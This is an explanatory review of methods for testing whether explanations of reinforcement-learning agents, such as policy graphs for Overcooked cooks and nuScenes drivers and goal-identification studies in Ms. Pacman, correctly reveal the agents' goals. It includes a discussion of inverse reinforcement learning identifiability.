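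Montese and colleagues had less freedom in choosing goals, because they took them from traffic rules. However, they tried several discretisers and chose one that was "optimised for the metrics later presented".

An observer who has already adjusted the goals can still test them on fresh episodes, meaning recordings that were not used to build the graph or choose the goals. Testing on fresh episodes also corrects the threshold's bias towards states that happened to turn out well, which arises even when the goals were chosen honestly.

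Suppose a graph has many states that the agent visited only twice, and the agent's true probability of fulfilling a goal from each of them is 0.4. None of them should reach a threshold of 0.5. But by chance, the agent will have fulfilled the goal after one of the two visits in 48% of these states, and after both visits in another 16%. If the graph gives them values of 0.5 and 1 accordingly, the reported coverage of these states is 0.64 and the reliability is

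(0.48 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 1) / 0.64 ≈ 0.63.

In new games, the agent would fulfil the attributed intention only 40% of the time. The bias shrinks with more visits to a state, so it matters most in rare states, where an explanation may be most important.

Researchers could test the attributed intentions on new data by building the graph from 1,000 of the 1,500 games and counting how often the cook fulfilled those intentions in the other 500. They should hold out whole games rather than single timesteps, because neighbouring timesteps are nearly identical. Neither the cooking papers nor the driving paper reports coverage or reliability on held-out recordings. Montese and colleagues used all 830 scenes to build their main graph. The 2024 cooking paper comes closest, because it follows the intention values through one additional game. That game ends with the cook stuck beside the serving tile, in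 a state that is not in the graph.

Decoy goals test whether the method distinguishes a good guess from a bad one. A decoy is a goal that nobody thinks the agent has, such as carrying a dish to the onion dispenser. It should involve about as many states and actions as the real guess, and the agent should get about as many chances to fulfil it. If the decoy scores as well as the real guess, the real guess's score is not evidence that the agent has that goal.

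None of the papers used decoys on purpose, but the unsafe goals in the driving study are similar, since few people would expect a car to pursue them. Together, the safe goals covered 75.4% of the car's behaviour with a reliability of 91.6%, while the unsafe ones covered 6.2% with a reliability of 85.9%. The two groups differ much more in coverage than in reliability, but this is partly because the unsafe goals concern rarer situations, such as driving fast towards a cyclist, whereas the safe ones include staying in lane.

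The cooking papers, unlike the driving paper, used a random agent as a baseline. A random agent has no goals, so if it scores well on a goal, that goal must be easy to fulfil by accident. The baseline exposes goals like "move up, wherever you are", which would get excellent scores on the two measures alone.

The comparison is less informative for goals that require several steps, because a random cook seldom gets as far as holding soup. Its low coverage then shows only that it rarely reaches the relevant states, not how it would behave there. A fairer baseline would keep the trained cook's graph, replace its choices with random ones, and recompute the intention values. If only one of the six actions in each of A and B helps to deliver the soup and any other ends the attempt, B's value falls from 0.9 to 0.17 and A's from 0.72 to 0.03. An empty goal would keep its value of 1. But this calculation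 requires data on every action in every state, and a trained cook leaves many of them untried.

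## When a test fails, is the explanation, the goal or the agent at fault?

Suppose a policy graph hardly ever attributes the goal of serving soup to a cook. The observer may have guessed the wrong goal, or left out the one the cook pursues. The discretiser may have merged situations in which the cook behaves differently, so a high and a low chance of serving soup average out below the threshold. Training may have failed, so the cook pursues no goal consistently. Or the cook may be competent but have no dish because its partner never passes one. The score is low in each case, but the remedy might be a new goal, a new discretiser, more training or a better partner.

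### Looking for gaps

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose a repair procedure that works on single games rather than averages. A program replays a recorded game, finds the simplified state at each timestep and plots the intention value of every listed goal over time. A person then looks for two kinds of gap.

In an *unintentional region*, no goal reaches the commitment threshold for a long stretch. Either the agent has no goal it could show there, or nobody has listed its goal. In an *unfulfilled region*, the graph attributes an intention that the agent doesn't carry out. The intention value either drops back below the threshold or stays high for a long time without the agent fulfilling the intention. The researchers give several possible causes: the agent put a conflicting goal first, it behaved irrationally, it has a goal that nobody listed, or the discretiser fails to distinguish two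 different situations.

The person examines the states in the gap and decides what to change. They might add a goal, rank the existing goals by priority or rewrite the discretiser. If they have access to the agent, they might also retrain it.

The procedure finds the places that need an explanation, but the person has to diagnose the cause. A missing goal, for instance, can cause either kind of gap. The researchers also don't specify how long "a long time" is. This matters because the intention value has no deadline, so a cook that seems to have abandoned a pot at timestep 70 may still fill it at timestep 150.

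If nobody can record new games, the researchers suggest simulating them from the graph's probabilities. But simulated games contain only states and transitions already in the graph, so they can't reveal situations missing from it.

### One game in Random 0

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on one game in the Random 0 kitchen. In that game, the right-hand cook, which depends on its partner for onions and dishes, ends up stuck beside the serving tile.

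Between timesteps 40 and 70, the graph shows the cook intending to add an onion to each pot, but the cook uses only one. Its moves towards the two pots are identical until the last step, when it goes up for one pot and right for the other. The researchers found that it alternated between the pots in no particular order and concluded that it was choosing at random. They suggest that it would do better to prefer a pot that isn't already cooking. They therefore blame the agent, although a single goal of filling either pot would have closed this gap without changing the cook.

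The graph attributes no intention from timestep 200 to 280. When the researchers checked these states, they found that both pots held finished soup. The only useful step left was to serve it, which requires a dish, but the partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. The cook therefore could not fulfil any listed goal for a fifth of a full game.

The last gap runs from about timestep 300 to the end, when the cook gets stuck. The researchers think the partner probably caused this gap too, because its onions had crowded the counter by then. They recommend training the cook further on such cases.

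These diagnoses are plausible, but they depend on how the researchers read one game. Someone could test them by editing the game so that a dish appears on the counter at timestep 200. If the cook fetched the dish and served the soup, the partner was the problem. If the cook ignored it, the cook's training was at least partly to blame. Neither Overcooked paper reports such a test.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reported in 2025 that this cook spent 80% of its time in Random 0 waiting for onions, and that its intention values jumped when its partner passed it something. Its coverage in this kitchen therefore depends heavily on how its partner plays.

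### Low scores with different causes

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trained four cooks for each of the five kitchens in the 2024 experiments. Two learnt together from scratch, one imitated recorded human games, and one learnt to work with the imitator. A fifth cook acted at random. The researchers built each policy graph from 1,500 games and tested the three goals they had guessed, which were about filling pots and serving soup. The table shows the results at a commitment threshold of 0.5, with the most likely reason for each.

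| Cook | Kitchen | Pair's score | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup server from the pair that learnt together | Simple | 388 | About 15% coverage, very high reliability | Waits for soup much of the time |
| Right-hand cook from the pair that learnt together | Random 0 | 395 | 77% coverage, 91% reliability | The goals fit |
| Left-hand cook from the same pair | Random 0 | 395 | No intention attributed | The listed goals are out of its reach |
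| Cook trained with the imitator | Unident_s | 102 | Never in a position to fulfil a goal | Training failed |
| Random cook | Simple | 22 | Under 0.1% coverage, high reliability | Has no goal |

The right-hand cook in Random 0 has the best result. The cook in the game above worked in the same kitchen, and the researchers tested it against the same goals, but its intentions showed much less often. Neither the list of goals nor the layout can explain this difference, so it must come from the cooks or their partners.

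The left-hand cook in Random 0 scores nothing because it can reach neither a pot nor the serving tile. It can reach the shared counter, and it must have supplied every onion and dish that the right-hand cook used. The 2024 paper therefore recommends adding goals such as placing an onion or a plate on the counter. In 2025, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues instead called the two left-hand cooks "intentionless" and left them out of the figure, as its caption states. "Intentionless" can only mean that the cooks had none of the *listed* intentions. Leaving them out also removes the clearest example of a good agent failing a test because the observer's list of goals was incomplete.

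To add the missing goal properly, the researchers would also have to change the discretiser, which doesn't record which counter the cook is facing. The closest available goal, "holding an onion, interact", applies equally to the shared counter and any other.

The cook in Unident_s also lacks attributed intentions, but for a different reason. The kitchen gives each cook access to what it needs, but this cook never got into a position to fulfil any of the goals. The researchers credit its partner with all of the pair's 102 points and call this cook's behaviour random. The pair that learnt together scored 758 in the same kitchen.

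"Random" may be too strong a word for the cook. Its action entropy is between 1.74 and 1.86 bits, depending on the discretiser, which is about as unpredictable as an even choice among three or four actions rather than six. The pair's score also fell when copies replaced the cook, which shouldn't happen if the cook was useless. The cook may have helped its partner in ways the goals don't describe, or the copies may have got in the partner's way.

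A team can also have a goal that not every member has. In Unident_s, one cook from the pair that scored 758 never served soup but often filled pots. The designers wanted the pair to serve soup, but the test correctly rejects "it wants to serve soup" for this cook, and neither the cook nor the graph is at fault.

The random cook's high reliability in the Simple kitchen is based on fewer than 600 timesteps. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that during those timesteps, the cook was in states from which random moves eventually fulfil a goal.

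### Separating a blocked agent from an unwilling one

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) offers a way to tell whether an agent can't fulfil a goal or isn't trying to. It compares the agent with the best and worst possible policies for reaching the goal. If P_max and P_min are the probabilities of reaching the goal under those two policies, and P_π is the probability under the agent's own policy, then for a given state

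scope of agency = P_max − P_min,

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices can affect the chance of reaching the goal, and the intention quotient measures how well the agent uses that influence. For the left-hand cook in Random 0 and the goal of serving soup, P_max, P_min and P_π are all 0. The scope is therefore 0 and the quotient is undefined, so the result is inconclusive. For the cook in Unident_s, a good policy would almost certainly have served soup eventually, so P_max is close to 1, while P_min and P_π are 0. The scope is wide and the quotient is 0, which is strong evidence that the cook was not pursuing the goal.

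Suppose a cook is waiting for a dish, its partner passes one in time in only 20% of games, and the cook always serves the soup when this happens. Its intention value is 0.2, well below a threshold of 0.5, but its quotient is 1 because no policy could do better. The scope is also only 0.2, so the evidence is weak. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that uses the same two quantities, therefore reports degrees of evidence rather than a yes or no.

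The method requires a model of what would happen if the agent behaved differently. A simulator can provide this for Overcooked, but a policy graph can't, because it contains only actions that the agent took.

### Who was driving?

In 2025, Montese and colleagues studied 830 nuScenes scenes, each about 20 seconds long with two frames per second. The scenes total roughly 33,000 frames, or four and a half hours of driving. They describe the study as explaining an autonomous vehicle.

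*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert drivers drove the cars "non-autonomously". The paper that introduced the dataset, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), describes the car as an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads, which leaves open who was driving. The goals in the driving study are therefore guesses about human drivers.

This doesn't invalidate the technique, which needs only a record of behaviour, whoever produced it. But the results can't show how well the technique explains driving software, or whether such software obeys the law. They also don't describe any single driver, because the graph pools recordings from Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. The eleven features that describe a state don't include the city, so the goal of turning left covers both turns across oncoming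 traffic in Boston and turns in Singapore that don't cross it.

The recordings also don't represent ordinary driving. Caesar and colleagues hand-picked interesting scenes, such as those with dense traffic, rare vehicles or risky situations. Coverage is a share of time, so it depends on which scenes they chose.

### Safe and unsafe goals

Montese and colleagues defined nine safe goals and four unsafe ones. Five of the safe goals are manoeuvres: keeping to the lane, turning left or right at an intersection, and changing lanes to the left or right. The other four are braking or stopping for traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians at a crosswalk and pedestrians elsewhere. The unsafe goals are ignoring stop signs, ignoring pedestrians at low speed, ignoring them at higher speeds, and accelerating at high speed towards a cyclist or motorcyclist.

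At a threshold of 0.5, all the goals together had a reliability of 92.0% and covered 75.7% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more than the safe goals alone. The unsafe goals covered 6.2% of the time, so they overlapped with the safe goals for 5.9% of the time. For about 95% of the time that the graph attributed an unsafe intention to the driver, it also attributed a safe one.

This overlap occurs easily under the definitions. A driver fulfils the goal of keeping to the lane by going straight, accelerating or braking in it, so a driver who accelerates towards a pedestrian in the same lane is both keeping to the lane and ignoring the pedestrian. The combined score uses whichever goal has the higher intention value and counts the moment as explained, although an auditor would want to know that the driver was ignoring the pedestrian.

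Keeping to the lane is also the only goal that the graph attributes often, and it is easy to fulfil. Fong and colleagues describe supporting evidence from research on planning software. On nuScenes, a program given only the car's own past and present motion predicted its path as well as the best systems, and better than some that also used cameras, laser scanners or maps. Cars mostly continue what they are doing over a few seconds, so high scores for lane keeping may show little more than that.

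The other goals depend on much less data. The graph attributed the intention of letting pedestrians cross at a crosswalk 1.0% of the time, which is about 330 frames, or less than three minutes of driving. That intention had a reliability of 83.6%. Montese and colleagues suggest that in the remaining 16.4% of cases, the car may have steered around the pedestrians, the pedestrians may have been in another lane, or they may have been workers or police officers directing traffic. They propose a more detailed pedestrian feature, in effect blaming the description of the states. But a driver who failed to give way would produce the same score. The unfulfilled cases make up only about 50 frames, so somebody could check the camera images to see what happened.

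When the graph attributed an intention to ignore pedestrians, the predicted rate of fulfilment was 85.5% at medium or high speed and 78.9% at low speed. Montese and colleagues call this dangerous. But any action other than braking fulfils the goal for higher speeds, and the pedestrian feature doesn't record whether the person is in the car's path, so some of these cases may have been harmless.

### Red lights and missing stop signs

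When every traffic light was assumed to be red, the goal of braking or stopping at a light had a reliability of 83.6%. Montese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to green lights. The paper gives the same figure for crosswalks and stop signs, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Whatever the exact reliability score, we can't tell from it whether the drivers obeyed traffic lights. The score includes only states from which the driver will probably brake or stop, so it may leave out many drives through green lights. A driver who stops only on red could get the same score as one who sometimes brakes near lights regardless of colour. Fong and colleagues mention an extension that could fix this, OpenLane-V2, which adds the status of traffic lights to nuScenes recordings.

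Montese and colleagues got another odd result when they built separate graphs for day and night. The daytime graph attributed the intention of stopping at a stop sign 2.6% of the time and of ignoring it 3.6%. At night, both figures were zero. They suggest three possible explanations: limits of the vehicle's visual system, errors in the labels for signs, or night scenes from areas without stop signs.

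If neither goal ever appears in the night graph, the vehicle's vision can't be the reason when a person was driving. Strange driving can't be the reason either, because the two goals are opposites. In any state where they apply, their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them reaches the threshold. The night graph must therefore contain no such state. Either the cars never approached a stop sign at night, or the signs are missing from the data.

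### The braking that looked wrong

The scene where another vehicle cuts in shows how several faults can occur together. A driver merges onto a main road and is changing lanes to the left when a car from the far-left lane moves across without signalling. The driver brakes almost to a stop, then completes the lane change.

When the driver brakes, the graph assigns it the intention of changing lanes to the *right*, with a value of 0.589. According to the graph, the best way to do that is to accelerate while turning right. Montese and colleagues blame the mismatch on their list of goals, which lacked obstacle avoidance, rather than on the driver.

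The program's weak answer, that braking served a lane change to the left, partly hid the missing goal. Under the method's rule, only a goal that reaches the threshold may explain an action, and the paper names only the lane change to the right as reaching it at that moment. If the lane change to the left was below the threshold, the program should have called the braking unintentional, which would have shown directly that a goal was missing.

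The scene had a second problem. The driver began moving left soon after merging, but the intention value for that lane change rose only later. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to the map, which omits a stretch of lane divider that exists on the road, so the car's position was wrong in the simplified states. They found this error by comparing the plot with the recorded scene, and it was not visible in the average scores.

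Adding obstacle avoidance to the list of goals would require a feature such as the distance to the object ahead or how fast it is approaching. The current feature for objects ahead is "yes" for debris and traffic cones but also for any other four-wheeled vehicle in traffic, so a goal defined as "object ahead, brake" would count every routine slowdown behind another car as avoiding an obstacle.

### Fitting the goals and the description to each other

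Repairs like this one often change the goals and the state description together. Montese and colleagues consider it essential that the features match the hypothesised goals, and they optimised their discretiser for the scores they reported. Some matching is necessary, but a researcher who can change both the goals and the state description can improve the scores without learning anything about the agent.

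Suppose a cook spends 30% of its time in state L, from which it serves soup with probability 0.8, and 20% in state R, from which it serves with probability 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, only L counts, so coverage is 30% and reliability 0.8. If the researcher merges the two states, the new state has an intention value of

(0.30 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3) / 0.50 = 0.6.

Coverage rises to 50%, and reliability falls to 0.6. The cook hasn't changed, but the explanation "it intends to serve soup" now also applies in R, where it is usually wrong. A researcher can merge the states to get more coverage or keep them apart to get more reliability, and present either result as support for the same goal.

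Splitting a state can also increase the goal's coverage. The goal gets no credit for a state with a value of 0.4, but if a new feature divides that state into two equally common ones with values of 0.7 and 0.1, the goal covers half of the time spent there. The split is a real discovery if the feature affects what the agent does, but it may also reflect a chance pattern in the recordings. A researcher who tries many features will eventually find one that splits the data favourably.

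One feature in the driving study records the driver's "intended course of action" at the next intersection. The goal of turning left applies when this feature is "left", the car is at the end of its road and the driver is already steering left. Turning left fulfils the goal. The recordings don't include the drivers' plans, so the feature's value presumably comes from the turn they later made. If so, the state description already includes the outcome that the intention value is supposed to predict, and the goal will score well even if the graph has captured nothing about the driver.

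Checks from outside this loop can contradict the scores. For the cook trained with the imitator in the Simple kitchen, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues would choose one of the two simpler discretisers based on coverage and reliability, but those two produced the copies that lost the most points. In Random 0, coverage and reliability hardly differed between the four discretisers, although two of them produced copies that never earned a point. The researchers say they had expected the two kinds of measure to agree. A graph that merges two situations also computes its intention values from the merged state, so those values can fail to show that the situations differ.

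Researchers can even change the agent to fit the explanation. In 2025, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggested removing or discouraging actions that no listed intention explains, which they think could make an agent more rational. This might help the cook that kept turning back to the counter with soup in its hands. But it would also remove everything the left-hand cook does in Random 0, including passing onions and dishes. The right-hand cook would then get no ingredients, and the pair's score would fall from 395 points to zero.

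## Do explanations help people recognise a goal that the experimenters know?

A policy graph can support a guessed goal, but there is no known goal to check the guess against. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the agents themselves, each with a different reward function. They then show people an explanation of what one agent does, ask which goal it has, and check the answers against the reward function used in training rather than an observer's guess.

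### Agents trained for the test

Gyevnar and Towers proposed this method in January 2025. Researchers write several non-overlapping reward functions for the same environment, train a separate policy on each, and describe each goal in ordinary language. A participant sees a state and an explanation of one policy, then picks that policy's goal from the list. In Gyevnar and Towers's computer game, the listed goals for the soldier might be to protect the villager, kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible. The list includes senseless goals like the last one because an agent can have a goal that no person would choose.

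Most researchers who test explanations on people ask them to rate how clear or satisfying an explanation is. Gyevnar and Towers object that these ratings record opinions and can change with the wording of the question or with who answers it. They prefer to test whether people can use an explanation to do something, such as find a fault or name a goal. They would still collect ratings alongside the test, because people who are confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than people who never saw an explanation.

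### Four players of Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call goal identification, and reported it in October 2025. In Ms. Pacman, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained agents on four reward functions:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
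- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every timestep alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every timestep alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The first kind of explanation was a video. A program searched the agent's training record for a moment similar to the one on the screen and played what the agent had done next.

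The second was a summary of the rewards the agent expected. For each action, many agents estimate only the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) changes the network to give a separate estimate for each coming timestep. In its example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 5% per timestep, the totals are similar, at 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The separate estimates are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for going up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for going down, which shows that one route leads to a single late reward and the other to several early ones. Participants in the Ms. Pacman study saw a graph and a written summary of the next 40 timesteps.

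The third was a sentence giving the agent's next action. The fourth was a saliency map made with SARFA, a method from *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019). SARFA alters one part of the screen and checks how the agent's estimates of its actions' values change. It computes Δp, the drop in the chosen action's value relative to the others, and K, which is close to 1 if the other actions keep their values relative to one another. The part's score is 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is high only if both K and Δp are high.

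The table shows the results, participants' confidence in each answer, and their average rating of how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers | Felt understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
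| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video. With it, 44 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with five with the saliency map. About five in a hundred would do so by guessing.

With the video, people still confused goals that lead to similar play. For the agent trained to eat dots, more people chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" (46) than the right answer (41). For the agent trained to lose a life, 45 people chose the right answer, 28 chose pills and ghosts, and 21 chose survival.

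With the reward summary, people did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. They recognised "lose a life" 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only goal with negative rewards. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%.

With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a goal differ from those the network relies on. A highlighted ghost, for example, could mean that the agent is hunting it or running away from it.

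The researchers developed the two most successful explanation methods themselves. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same survey, presents both as new. This could not have affected the marking, since the right answers were fixed in advance. But a question about long-term goals favours explanations that cover what comes later, as these two do, over ones that cover only the next action.

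The survey itself may also partly explain the low scores. Some participants said they were confused by the task or the explanations, and the researchers did not check whether people were still paying attention after the introduction. The median participant finished the whole survey in 14 minutes.

### Did people prefer sensible goals?

Each goal was correct equally often, but when participants knew only the next action, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, "eat dots" in 111, "lose a life" in 86 and "eat energy pills and ghosts" in 59. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than to die, but say this needs more research.

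This preference would explain much of people's apparent success in recognising the "survive" goal. They identified the "survive" agent 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" for about 33% of the questions about the other agents. Seeing the next action therefore helped, but much less than comparing 46.5% with chance would suggest. For the other three goals together, they were right about 23% of the time, close to the 21% expected if they had given the same mix of answers without looking at the action.

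The answers only partly fit a preference for sensible goals. Eating pills and ghosts is an ordinary way to play, but it was the least popular choice, and more people chose "lose a life". The choices also changed with the explanation. People who watched videos chose pills and ghosts at least 143 times, not counting their answers about the "survive" agent. A fixed preference among the four goals would not lead people to choose pills and ghosts 59 times with one explanation and at least 143 times with another.

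People may also have chosen "survive", whatever they expected of a player, because almost any single move is compatible with staying alive. Most moves also lead towards some dots, but fewer lead towards an energy pill or a blue ghost.

### Feeling sure and being right

Participants rated the next action almost as helpful for understanding the goal as the video (3.50 and 3.56), but they were only about half as accurate with it. They rated the reward summary lowest, although it had the second-highest accuracy. A developer choosing explanations by these ratings would therefore have preferred the next action and the saliency map to the reward summary, even though participants were more accurate with the reward summary than with either.

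People's confidence in an answer predicted its accuracy only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were right, but five are too few to matter. For the next action, accuracy stayed at about 29% from "unconfident" to "confident" and fell to 21% for "very confident", though that group had only 48 answers. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't establish whether an explanation works, and that people were often badly overconfident.

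Research on other AI systems has had similar results. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions after seeing explanations that were fully or only partly correct. With fully correct explanations, 59% said they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were only 55% correct, 37% still said so. Participants' ratings on the study's five questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but at most 0.24 with how well people predicted the decisions. The ratings therefore seem to measure something consistently, but mostly not the ability to predict the AI. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites earlier evidence that inadequate explanations can give people, especially non-experts, an illusion of understanding.

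### What a comparison group would add

Gyevnar and Towers advise including a group that gets no explanation. The Ms. Pacman study had no such group, but one would have averaged 25% accuracy. The researchers paired each of the 20 screenshots with explanations of all four agents, so a screenshot by itself gives no clue to the right answer. Even a strong preference for some goals would not change that average.

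Their choices would be more informative than their accuracy. If they also chose "survive" 36% of the time, people would seem to prefer that answer even without an explanation. If they spread their answers evenly, something about the next action must have led people towards "survive". Their confidence would also help test Towers and colleagues' claim that the explanations caused people to overestimate their ability, since people might have been just as confident with a screenshot alone.

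The video shows the agent playing, so some of its 53% may come from watching the agent rather than from the program's choice of a similar moment. A comparison group that watched equally long clips picked at random would show how much the choice adds.

In the chess study by Puri and colleagues, forty experienced players tried to solve 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map and some without. They solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA, and only 41% and 25% with two older kinds of map. The older maps seem to have made the players worse, and we can tell this only because some puzzles had no map. SARFA helped here but failed in Ms. Pacman, so an explanation can help with one task and not another. The chess players knew that the aim was to find the winning move, and the map showed them which pieces to look at.

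Researchers can also use a placebo, an explanation with no useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations, placebos and no explanations for people solving puzzles. From practice to the test, scores stayed steady for people given useful explanations but fell in the other two groups, sharply in the placebo group. In Ms. Pacman, a placebo might be "the agent moves left because it judges this to be the best action". If people became more confident after reading it, the increase would come from receiving an explanation, not from its content.

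### Two earlier studies with comparison groups

Two older studies also trained agents on different rewards, and both found that some explanations helped. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used a driving game with 127 participants and Pacman with 159, after exclusions. For each pair of reward sources, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

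The explanation was a bar chart that split the agent's expected reward by source. Some participants saw the charts and others watched short videos. Within each group, some saw moments when the agent's choice mattered most and others saw moments picked at random. The bar charts improved accuracy in both games, while choosing important moments clearly helped only in Pacman. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were right with charts of important moments, compared with 18% with videos of random moments. Confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups.

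The Pacman result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers determined the right answers by observing each agent's actions and its estimates of future reward over several games, and the bar charts showed participants the same kind of estimates. A participant could therefore do well by reading off the tallest bar. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well.

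Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, trained three Pacman agents: one to score points, mainly by eating blue ghosts; one to eat energy pills; and one to avoid dying. Participants saw five game states with the agent's action in each and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. Two groups also saw counterfactuals, edited pictures meant to show how the state would have to differ for the agent to act differently. For example, if an agent heads for a pill once the ghost is removed from the picture, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

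Participants could score up to three points, one for each agent. They averaged 0.8 without counterfactual explanations, 1.18 with counterfactuals from an older method and 1.65 with those from the new one. Picking at random among the 21 possible answers would earn about 0.3, so the group without explanations had learnt something from the states and actions alone.

Part of the gain may come from uneven exclusions. Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, which removes careless participants from the explanation groups but not from the comparison group, which saw no counterfactuals. They recruited 30 people per group and kept all 30 in the comparison group, but only 23 in the group that saw the new counterfactuals.

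The people who understood the agents better were no more satisfied. Average satisfaction was 3.77 out of 5 without explanations and 3.20 with the older counterfactuals, and the new counterfactuals did not raise it either. Better understanding also did not help people choose which agent should play for them. Huber and colleagues think that choice also requires knowledge of the game. A reckless player can earn more points by eating blue ghosts than a player who survives longer, though people often assume that the longest survivor scores most.

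Towers and colleagues say that both studies, like theirs, found that people perform poorly while feeling confident. Both did find a weak link between ratings and performance, but this summary omits the gains they also found. The accuracy figures can't be compared directly, because guessing would give 33% in Septon's study, where each question had three possible answers, but would earn about 10% of the points in Huber's task.

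No replication of the Ms. Pacman study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) includes the nearest parallel, as a small part of the work. Participants saw how a language model's answers changed during training and chose the objective behind the change from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time when a program had selected typical and varied examples, and 25.5% of the time with random examples. Selecting the examples therefore helped, but most answers were still wrong.

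Other recent studies of game-playing agents test different abilities. *CausalXRL* (2026) has a control group but asks people to predict what will happen a few steps later. *ReShap* asks people to work out the next action and rate their trust in the agent.

### What the test cannot measure

People can choose the right goal because of a false explanation. Suppose a program explained the dot-eating agent with a video of an expert human clearing the maze. Most participants would choose "eat dots" and be marked correct, although the video would show nothing about how the agent plays. The next-action sentence, by contrast, was true but almost useless. Goal identification therefore measures how useful an explanation is to the listener, and researchers need a separate test of whether it accurately describes the agent.

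The test also can't be used for explanations that state the goal. "It picked up a dish in order to serve soup" contains the answer, so a question about the cook's goal would only test reading. This excludes many of the explanations that policy graphs produce. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking about sub-goals instead, such as whether the soldier is about to cross the nearest bridge. But they know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers might have to label the sub-goals by hand. The correct answers would then depend on human guesses again.

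Scores also depend on which goals are on the list. If the researchers had replaced "lose a life" with a fourth goal that earned positive rewards, accuracy with the reward summary might have fallen to around 30%. Someone auditing an unfamiliar agent has no list certain to contain the right goal, and has to come up with the candidates first.

Finally, the marking assumes that each agent learnt the goal it was trained on. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes performed poorly at their goals, and suggest training them for up to 200 million steps instead of 10 million. If the "survive" agent had instead learnt to chase dots, an accurate explanation would lead people to answer "eat dots", and the researchers would mark them wrong.

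Septon and colleagues addressed this risk in Pacman by watching full games before deciding what each agent preferred. Their maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent with no special weighting concentrates on them, even though each is worth less than any other reward. An answer key based on the reward values alone would therefore have been wrong. But an answer key based on watching the agent depends once again on somebody's interpretation of its behaviour.

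## Can behaviour alone show which goal an agent has?

Behaviour can rule out some goals, but it can't single one out unless the observer assumes something about the agent, such as how competent it is. The Ms. Pacman study of goal identification assumed that each agent had learnt the goal its training rewarded. An auditor with only a record of behaviour needs other assumptions, and several formal results show how much the auditor's conclusion depends on them.

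### Several rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows how the environment works and sees an agent that always acts optimally. Even then, the same policy can be optimal for many different reward functions.

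Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition that Ng and Russell derived. A policy π is optimal under a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward in each state, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor applied to a reward for each step of delay. The condition means that the agent could not gain by switching to another action in any state. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it because all actions are then equally good, so every policy is compatible with having no goal.

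Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Amin and Singh treat this as only a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. They are more concerned with reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y also gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. An experimenter can find out whether y is rewarding by moving the walls. Suppose x is now 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If a reward's value is multiplied by 0.8 for each step of delay, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

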